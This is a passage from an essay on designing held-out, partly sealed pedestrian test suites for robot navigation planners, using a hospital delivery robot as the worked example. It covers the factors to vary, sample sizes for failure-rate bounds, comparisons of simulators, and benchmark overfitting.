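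Both Chicago companies give a top speed of 5 miles per hour, or 2.2 m/s, although they say the robots slow down near pedestrians. That top speed is more than four times the limit of Wang's robot and almost seven times the speed of the hallway robot. Laboratory trials at the two lower speeds do not test the faster part of a pavement robot's range.

In October 2026, a delivery robot built by Starship entered a crossing in Tallinn on a red light, and a bus braked hard. The transport company said that up to nine passengers were injured (ERR News, *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*). Starship's operations chief said that its robots had covered 24 million km on 11 million deliveries and had passed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times (Rhein-Zeitung, *Mehrere Verletzte*, 2026).

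Kilometres are a poor measure of exposure to pedestrians. Over 24 million km, robots that pass one person per kilometre have 24 million encounters, while robots that pass ten have 240 million. The same number of collisions would give rates per encounter that differ by a factor of ten.

The 4,000 passes would put the failure rate at that junction below about one in 1,300, with 95% confidence, if conditions and software had stayed the same. But Starship said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot, and that its light sensor hadn't worked properly, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*. Few earlier passes are likely to have combined all three conditions. Starship also plans to change the software, so the record will apply less well to the new version.

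The Tallinn crash began with a misread traffic light, and the Chicago robots hit fixed structures, so these incidents are weak evidence of how well a planner navigates crowds. The robots also may not have been using a planner trained by reinforcement learning. At the time of CBS News Chicago's report, Serve's robots routinely ran autonomously, but Coco's did not.

Collision records can also understate how often robots would fail without human help. Starship's robots generally move on their own, but an office team can take over, according to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. In an invented example, a fleet makes 10,000 trips with one collision and 200 takeovers. If one takeover in twenty prevented a collision, the robots would have had 11 collisions without help, but the public record would show only one. An operator could estimate the share of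 takeovers that prevented collisions by rerunning each one in simulation without the human's command, but the simulated pedestrians' reactions would again depend on the pedestrian model.

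## What a held-out pedestrian test suite would need to contain

A test suite can't cover every place where robots meet people, so its builders have to begin by stating where the robot will work. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, similarly recommend judging a robot in the context of its use. They note that arriving matters more than politeness for a hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor.

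Suppose a robot carries medicine and laundry along the ground floors of general hospitals, on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., at up to 1 m/s. Its test suite must include wheelchairs, beds and hurried staff, but can leave out bicycles and snow. Passing would be weak evidence of how the same robot would perform in a school.

The builders also have to define failure before running any tests. For the hospital robot, a sensible definition is any contact with a person while the robot is moving. Time-outs and cases where someone walks into a robot that has already stopped each need a separate count.

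### What has to vary

The table lists the factors that matter in such a hospital and the data that could set their ranges and frequencies.

| Factor | What the suite varies | Data that could set its range and frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Density | People per square metre along the route | Overhead sensors running for several full weeks |
| Flow | Shares of people walking with, against and across the robot | The same tracks, split by hour |
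| Layout | Free width, doorways, junctions, parked beds and trolleys | Floor plans and repeated measurements of the free width |
| Walking speed | Speeds from the slowest patients to running staff | Overhead tracks, including the slowest and fastest 1% |
| Groups | Size, spacing and willingness to split | Hand-labelled video; robot logs for splitting |
| Children | Height, speed and distance from an adult | Observers' counts by hour; tracks of people below a set height |
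| Mobility aids | Width, turning space and speed | Equipment dimensions, counts on site, timed walks with volunteers |
| Distraction | Delay before a person notices the robot, if they do | Counts of phone use; reaction times from trials |
| Sudden turns | Stops, reversals and sharp turns per minute of walking | Overhead tracks |
| Blocked views | Distance at which robot and person can first see each other | Sight lines from the floor plan at sensor height; arrival times at corners |
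| Yielding and testing | Stepping aside, holding course, blocking or touching the robot | Logs and video from robots in similar places |

Public recordings can supply starting values for some of these. Francis and colleagues list the SG-LSTM data set, which has the sizes, speeds and spacing of groups on a university campus, and CrowdBot, which includes contact forces. But hospital visitors don't walk like students, so local measurements should replace these values where possible.

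Data on how people yield to a robot or test it can only come from recordings with a robot present. One such collection, SACSoN, covers 75 hours of a Roomba-based robot driving itself indoors, with more than 4,000 human-robot interactions, or about 53 per hour. If one person in a thousand blocks the robot on purpose, an observer needs 2,995 independent encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take about 56 hours at SACSoN's rate. People may also treat a robot vacuum cleaner differently from a hospital cart.

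It is easier to find a plausible range of pedestrian speeds and distances than to find how often each value occurs. Tan and colleagues report that the speeds and distances in their simulated populations overlap with those in THÖR, a set of recordings of people and a robot in a furnished laboratory. This overlap supports the limits they chose, but it doesn't show what share of the test pedestrians should walk at 0.6 m/s or at 1.8 m/s.

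The factors are also correlated. Visiting hours bring more children, larger groups and denser crowds, while a shift change brings fast walkers who know the building. A generator that draws each factor independently will produce too few of these combinations and too many that never occur. Drawing a quarter-hour from the recordings and setting all the factors from it keeps the combinations realistic.

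### A representative set and a stress set

A tester needs a representative set, in which each kind of encounter appears as often as it does in the hospital, to estimate how often the robot will fail. The tester also needs a stress set, which concentrates on difficult encounters, to find out what makes the robot fail.

The representative set doesn't have to use the natural proportions directly. Suppose that blind corners with a distracted person make up 2% of encounters. A plain sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them. The tester can run 300 instead and correct for the extra episodes by weighting each cell:

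$$\hat p = \sum_c w_c\,\frac{f_c}{n_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of real encounters that belong to cell $c$, $n_c$ is the number of episodes run in that cell, and $f_c$ is the number of those episodes that fail. Errors in the weights carry over into the estimate $\hat p$. If the planner fails in 10% of those corner encounters and their weight is 2%, they add 0.2 percentage points to the estimated overall failure rate. If their true share is 4%, they should add 0.4 points.

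A stress set doesn't weight encounters by how often they occur, so its failure rate means very little. Forty failures in 200 stress episodes may reflect a poor planner or a tester who is good at finding hard cases. A more useful result is the mildest change that makes the planner fail. For example, the tester can start with an ordinary encounter at a corner and shorten the distance at which a person becomes visible until the robot hits them. If planner A first fails at 1.5 m and planner B at 0.9 m, B handles blind corners better.

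Some stress episodes may be impossible to pass, and the tester has to check for this from the start of the episode. Suppose the robot can brake at 1 m/s². From 1 m/s it takes one second to stop and travels 0.5 m, while a person approaching at 1.34 m/s walks 1.34 m. If they first see each other less than 1.84 m apart and neither turns, braking can't prevent contact. But a robot that had slowed to 0.3 m/s before the corner would need a gap of only 0.45 m, so the planner could have avoided this failure by slowing down earlier.

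When a planner fails a stress test, the tester should look for similar encounters in the recordings. If they are fairly common, the representative set has missed them and needs correcting. The failing episode can also become a regression test, which checks that a later version of the planner doesn't reintroduce the fault.

### What to keep out of training

The suite needs whole pedestrian models, layouts and buildings that are absent from training, not just new random draws from the training generator. A model's name is a poor guide to whether it differs from the others. *Arena 3.0* (Kästner, Shcherbyna and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation platform for robot navigation with nine pedestrian models. Pedsim and Passthrough both use the social force model by Helbing and colleagues, so a developer who trains with one and tests with the other has held out almost nothing. Similarly, RVO2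 extends ORCA, and Bonding is a variation of Evacuation. Models that share most of their rules should count as one family, and developers should not use a held-out family for training, tuning or choosing between planners.

A poor result is hard to explain if the pedestrians and the building both changed. A tester can first run the planner in a new building with familiar pedestrians, then in a familiar building with new pedestrians, and then change both. If the planner fails only when both change, the combination caused the failure.

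If the robot will serve only one building, training on that building's floor plan is reasonable. The suite should then hold out whole weeks of recordings, not scattered minutes.

Part of the suite should remain sealed. An organisation with no planner in the competition should keep these scenarios, and developers would send it their programs. This is practical. According to Francis and colleagues, teams could upload code to SEANavBench, a 2022 navigation challenge, and compare their results with other submissions. To keep the test sealed, the organisation would also have to withhold the layouts, the pedestrian models and any video of the runs.

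Each score a team receives reveals something about the hidden scenarios. If the team gets results for 60 cells after every small change to its planner, it can work out which changes suit the test. Limiting each team to two submissions a year would leave little room for this, provided the organisation treats closely related teams as one. The organisation should also publish every result, or teams could submit under several names and announce only the best score.

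Developers still need to know where their planner fails. The organisation running the suite can report that a planner did badly at crowded blind corners with distracted pedestrians, while keeping the test scenarios secret. Once it retires a set of scenarios, it can release them in full so others can check the scores and train on the scenarios.

### Extra runs that make the scores interpretable

Reference planners help show whether a given failure rate, such as 4%, is good or bad for a particular cell. Francis and colleagues recommend a simple planner as a lower bound, such as one that drives straight and stops at obstacles, and, where feasible, an upper bound such as a human driver. The suite should add ORCA and one older learned planner with frozen weights, so that later results can be compared against the same baselines.

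The suite also needs a planner trained on the test crowd, to help show whether other planners do badly because the crowd is difficult or because it is unfamiliar. For the sealed part, the organisation has to train this planner itself, because giving developers the crowd would unseal it. The organisation should use each developer's training program if it can, since a different method might learn the crowd much better or worse.

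The suite also has to run each scenario without a robot, to give a baseline for pedestrian delay. Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals without making things worse for those around it, so every cell should report the average delay and the delay for the people who lose the most time, alongside the collision rate. If the results included only the collision rate, a planner could score well by blocking a doorway and forcing people to find another way round.

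Developers who make claims about a training method should submit several networks, say five, from separate training runs, and must not pick them by their scores.

The report should highlight the worst cells, with some caution. Suppose a planner has a true failure rate of 1% in each of 60 cells and is tested on 299 episodes per cell. It will fail about three times per cell on average, but the worst cell will typically show seven or eight failures, or around 2.5%, by chance alone. The tester should therefore retest the worst few cells on new episodes before anyone redesigns the planner.

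### Sixty cells for one hospital robot

A small version of the suite could use four layouts: a straight corridor, a blind corner, a narrow doorway and a lift lobby. Each comes with 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30 people per square metre. The five pedestrian types are attentive walkers, distracted walkers, hurried staff, people with mobility aids, and people who block or test the robot. In every cell, at least one person on the robot's route belongs to the stated type, and the others come from the hospital's usual mixture. This gives

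$$4 \times 3 \times 5 = 60 \text{ cells}$$

As in trials with real robots, showing a failure rate below 1% in one cell, with 95% confidence, takes 299 episodes without a failure. For all cells together that makes

$$60 \times 299 = 17{,}940 \text{ episodes}$$

Running 17,940 episodes is practical in a simple simulator. If the episodes are as long as those of Yao and colleagues, the test takes up to 3.6 million steps per network, about 18% of what they used to train one. Testing five networks would therefore take roughly as many steps as training one. With a real robot and three minutes per run, the same episodes would take 897 hours and require recruiting pedestrians.

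The 95% applies to each cell separately. A cell with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing, so if 20 of the 60 cells were that bad, one of them would pass by luck on average. A simple correction that gives 95% confidence in all 60 statements at once is to divide the permitted 5% error by 60. This raises the requirement to 706 clean episodes per cell, or 42,360 in total.

A rule that allows no failures also makes it very hard for good planners to pass. A planner that fails once in 1,000 episodes has a 74% chance of passing a single cell, but almost no chance of passing all 60, since it will fail about 18 times in 17,940 episodes. To have a 95% chance of passing all 60, it would need a failure rate of about one in 350,000. Allowing a few failures and running more episodes is more sensible. With the same 1% limit and the same confidence for one cell, the tester can allow one failure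 in 473 episodes or two in 628. The tester has to choose one of these rules in advance, because adding episodes after a failure until the planner passes would make a false pass more likely.

The calculation also covers only the four layouts in the suite. Suppose that they come from four hospitals chosen at random and the planner does well in all of them. The share of hospitals in which it would do badly could still be as high as

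$$1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 53\%$$

at 95% confidence. More episodes in the same four buildings won't lower this figure. Bringing it below 10% takes 29 hospitals, each with enough episodes to judge the planner there. A hospital group with only four buildings has no such problem, because it can test all of them.

### Getting by with fewer episodes

The simplest way to reduce the number of episodes is to stop requiring a result for every cell. If only the average failure rate across the hospital matters, 299 clean episodes in total are enough, as long as the tester draws them in the right proportions. But if they were spread evenly, each cell would get about five, and five clean episodes are compatible with a failure rate of 45% in that cell. A tester who takes this approach therefore accepts that the robot may do badly in some cells, such as those with patients using walking frames, as long as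 it does well overall.

A tester can instead set a looser limit for cells that rarely occur. Showing a rate below 5% takes only 59 clean episodes. If the 12 most common cells keep the 1% limit and the other 48 get the 5% limit, the total is

$$12 \times 299 + 48 \times 59 = 6{,}420$$

If the rare cells make up 10% of encounters, these limits keep the overall rate below $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 1.4\%$. This bound relies on knowing how rare the cells are. It also treats harm as equal across cells, so a rare cell with frail people or children should keep the strict 1% limit.

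Another option is to test only 20 of the 60 cells, which reduces the total to 5,980 episodes. If the tester chooses them well, these cells cover every pair of layout and pedestrian type, layout and density, and density and pedestrian type. This works if failures arise from one factor or from two together. It can miss a planner that fails only when a distracted person comes round a blind corner in a dense crowd, and a hospital would probably want to know about that failure.

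A tester could build a similar assumption into a statistical model, namely that layout, density and pedestrian type each raise or lower the log-odds of failure by a fixed amount, whatever the other two are. Ten parameters would then describe the failure rates in all 60 cells, and episodes in one cell would help to estimate the rates in others. But the experiments with simulated populations suggested that a corridor's width can change how much the pedestrians' habits matter, so the tester would need to check the assumption in at least some of the cells. The model is also of little use when there are hardly any failures to fit it to.

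Knowing where failures come from reduces the number of test episodes needed more than anything else. Suppose that in one blind-corner cell, only 10% of starting positions bring a person to the corner at the same time as the robot, and failures can occur only then. To keep the failure rate for the whole cell below 1%, the rate within those starting positions has to stay below 10%, which 29 episodes without a failure can show. That is a tenfold reduction in episodes, but it doesn't hold if the robot also hits people on the straight stretch before the corner. A few hundred ordinary episodes spread over many cells would be a reasonable check for such failures.

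Testers can also estimate the collision rate from near misses, which are more frequent. They measure how often the robot comes within 30, 20 and 10 cm of someone and extrapolate to contact. This assumes that collisions have the same causes as near misses. A robot that always keeps 40 cm from the people it detects but sometimes fails to detect a wheelchair would have few near misses and still collide.

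### What a 1% limit would mean in use

A hospital robot with 200 encounters a day and a failure rate of 1% would hit two people a day. No hospital would accept that unless the contacts were very light. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 episodes without a failure per cell, or 18 million for all 60 cells. Some simulators could run that many, but at such low rates, errors in the pedestrian models would affect the results far more than chance would.

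Robot-safety standards don't rely on the planner alone. Under ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, manufacturers identify the hazards of the whole machine and reduce them first through design, then protective devices, then instructions to users. ISO/TS 15066, written for industrial robots that work beside people, gives limits on contact force and pressure for different parts of the body. Neither prescribes a statistical test of a planner in simulated crowds. A planner can be safe enough for a light robot with soft edges and an independent emergency stop but not for a heavy cart. The tester should run the suite once with the emergency stop off, to measure the planner itself, and once with it on, to get results closer to what patients would experience.

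### How existing guidelines and simulators compare

The best-known starting point is the scenario card from Francis and colleagues, a standard form for describing an encounter. Their card for a frontal approach describes a robot and a person meeting head-on in a space wide enough for both to pass. It also lists each one's task, the measures of success, the ideal outcome and the ways to fail. The cards are deliberately broad so that they cover whatever people do, including stopping to answer the phone. Two teams can therefore follow the same card in corridors 1.8 m and 4 m wide and get very different scores. A test suite can keep the cards but has to add numerical detail. The entry for a blind corner would give the range of sight distances, how often each occurs, the recordings used to derive these figures, and whether the corner is public or sealed.

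Francis and colleagues also compared nine existing benchmarks, including SocNavBench. They marked five as not testing corner cases and only two as covering them through random variation.

Three newer tools come closer to parts of the specification. *Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues, 2026) extends the Arena platform with worlds that a program generates from a written description or an uploaded floor plan. In *NavIsaacLab*, simulated people learn their movements from motion-capture recordings to make their bodies more realistic. DynBench, released with a new planner in *FLUX* (Gong, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), keeps separate scenes for testing.

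| Requirement | Francis guidelines | Arena 5.0 | NavIsaacLab | DynBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of use | Each card names its context | Generated hospitals, offices and warehouses | 30 scenes, including homes and shops | Six large structured scenes |
| Pedestrian behaviour | Written description on each card | Social force models; some people block or run towards the robot | Learned or social-force paths, learned body movement | One rule for walking, pausing and looking around |
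| Held out from training | No rule for benchmarks | Left to the user | Left to the user | Scenes, but apparently not the pedestrian rule |
| Sealed portion | No rule for benchmarks | None described | None described | None described |
| Reference planners | A worst case and, if feasible, a strong planner or human | At least 18 planners | Several planners | 11 planners across six tasks |
| Test size | At least 30 runs on a real robot | 15 runs in each of 12 worlds | 30 scenes | 600 episodes |
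| Effect on people | Human ratings and distances | Several social measures | Social-compliance measures | Distances and intrusions, no delay |

Arena 5.0 would be the easiest of the three to turn into the hospital suite. It can generate hundreds of hospital worlds at one level of difficulty, and its scenarios include children in a warehouse. *Arena 4.0* (2024) describes generating endless pedestrian scenarios from labelled zones such as wards and offices. All these worlds come from the same generator, so even 500 new hospitals would be samples from the same distribution. Floor plans of real hospitals would be a better held-out set, and the platform already accepts them. Shcherbyna and colleagues ran each planner 15 times per world in their demonstration. Fifteen runs without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 18% on the failure rate in that world, so the suite would need about 20 times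 as many runs to lower that bound to about 1%.

The labels on simulated pedestrians also need to be checked against their behavior. In *Arena 3.0*, for example, pedestrians can text, talk in groups, or approach the robot and play with it. A pedestrian holding a phone is a good test of the camera software, but tests the planner only if that pedestrian also notices the robot later than others do.

DynBench holds out more than most benchmarks. It trains on 20 cluttered scenes with 20,000 episodes and tests on six others with larger, more orderly layouts. In the social navigation task, 10 to 15 people walk between three fixed points at 1.1 m/s, while the robot moves at up to 0.5 m/s. The new planner succeeded in 64.0% of these episodes and its closest rival in 59.3%. But an episode ends only when the robot gets stuck, runs out of time or reaches its goal, so a run can apparently count as a success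 even if the robot touches somebody. The hospital suite would have to change that rule, record contacts, and add pedestrians who follow different movement rules.

### The number of combinations

The factor table has far too many combinations to test them all. A real hospital has more than three walking speeds, but even three levels for each of the 11 factors would give $3^{11} = 177{,}147$ cells. Running 299 episodes in each cell would take about 53 million episodes.

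The tester therefore can't give a separate guarantee for every combination, but the representative set doesn't require one. Its precision depends on how many encounters the tester draws, not on how many kinds exist, just as a pollster doesn't need to interview every combination of age, job and town. If the planner gets through 3,000 randomly drawn encounters without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its average failure rate is below 0.1%, whether the hospital has 60 kinds of encounter or 60 million.

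The objection is right about rare combinations. If one encounter in 10,000 combines a running child, a blind corner and a bed blocking half the corridor, 3,000 draws will probably miss it. The stress set may include it if someone thinks to add it, or if a search program varies the factors automatically. Otherwise it will first appear when the robot is in use, so the hospital should keep recording near misses and operator takeovers after the robot passes the suite, and send the records to the suite's builders.

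### Whether simulated people are realistic

Critics can reasonably object that a suite with precise frequencies and thousands of episodes gives exact results only for simulated pedestrians. Francis and colleagues report that many researchers think no existing model of how humans react to robots is good enough.

Realistic movement doesn't guarantee realistic reactions to a robot, and even the movement is hard to get right. The simulated people in *NavIsaacLab* look much more like real walkers than the animated people built into the simulator do, covering about nine-tenths of the body poses in a reference set of motion-capture recordings, compared with about a third. Yet in a test with 3 to 15 of them per scene, 7.8% of their walks ended in a collision with another simulated person, a higher rate than among real hospital visitors.

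Testers can at least partly check simulated pedestrians' reactions by replaying the robot's recorded path instead of the pedestrians' paths. They take recordings of real people meeting a real robot, make the simulated robot repeat its recorded path, and start the simulated people where the real ones started. They then compare how early the real and simulated people changed course, how much room they left, and how many stopped. Builders who fit a pedestrian model to some of the recordings should keep others for this check. The check works only for robots that behave roughly like the recorded one, because a faster or larger robot might provoke different reactions.

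Several imperfect models are also more informative than one. If a planner passes with all the held-out pedestrian families, the result depends less on any one family's mistakes, although they could all share a mistake. If it passes with some and fails with others, the tester knows which encounter to stage with real people to settle the question. This is a much better use of 20 physical runs than a general demonstration. Staged runs can usually confirm or dismiss a common failure found in simulation but can't confirm thousands of successes, so failures in the suite deserve more trust than passes.

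### Training for the test

Once a score affects sales or publications, developers will train for it. Small, fixed test suites are the most vulnerable to this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LISN*, built a benchmark on Arena 3.0 with five tasks in a hospital and a warehouse, where pedestrians follow preset paths. The planner they present with it receives written rules for which settings to use when following a person or heading for a goal, two of the skills the tasks require. Those rules may simply be good design, but five tasks can't show whether they would work as well elsewhere.

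Training on the public factors is fine. A developer who reads that the suite contains distracted people and blind corners, and then trains on thousands of both, has probably built a better hospital robot. Training becomes a problem when it improves a planner on the suite's particular corners but not on others.

Regular replacement makes this measurable. Suppose that after two years the organisation builds a fresh sealed set by the same procedure and runs both recent planners and the frozen reference planners on the old and new sets. The amount that developers have learned about the old set is roughly

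$$L = (S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}})_{\text{recent}} - (S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}})_{\text{frozen}}$$

where $S$ is the average success rate. If recent planners succeed in 97% of old episodes and 91% of new ones, while the frozen planners score 80% and 79%, then $L$ is $6 - 1 = 5$ percentage points. The frozen planners show that the new set is about one point harder, and the other five points are probably the effect of fitting the old test. The correction is rough, because a harder set may not affect strong and weak planners equally. A large $L$ would still be a good reason to retire the old set early.

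Buildings and recordings are fairly easy to replace, since there are many hospitals. Pedestrian models are harder to replace. Excluding the one that only makes people walk in circles for demonstrations, the nine in Arena 3.0 belong to about five families at most, and developers can already train with all of them. The organisation would have to keep building new models from recordings of people meeting robots, and each would be useful only until developers learned to handle it.
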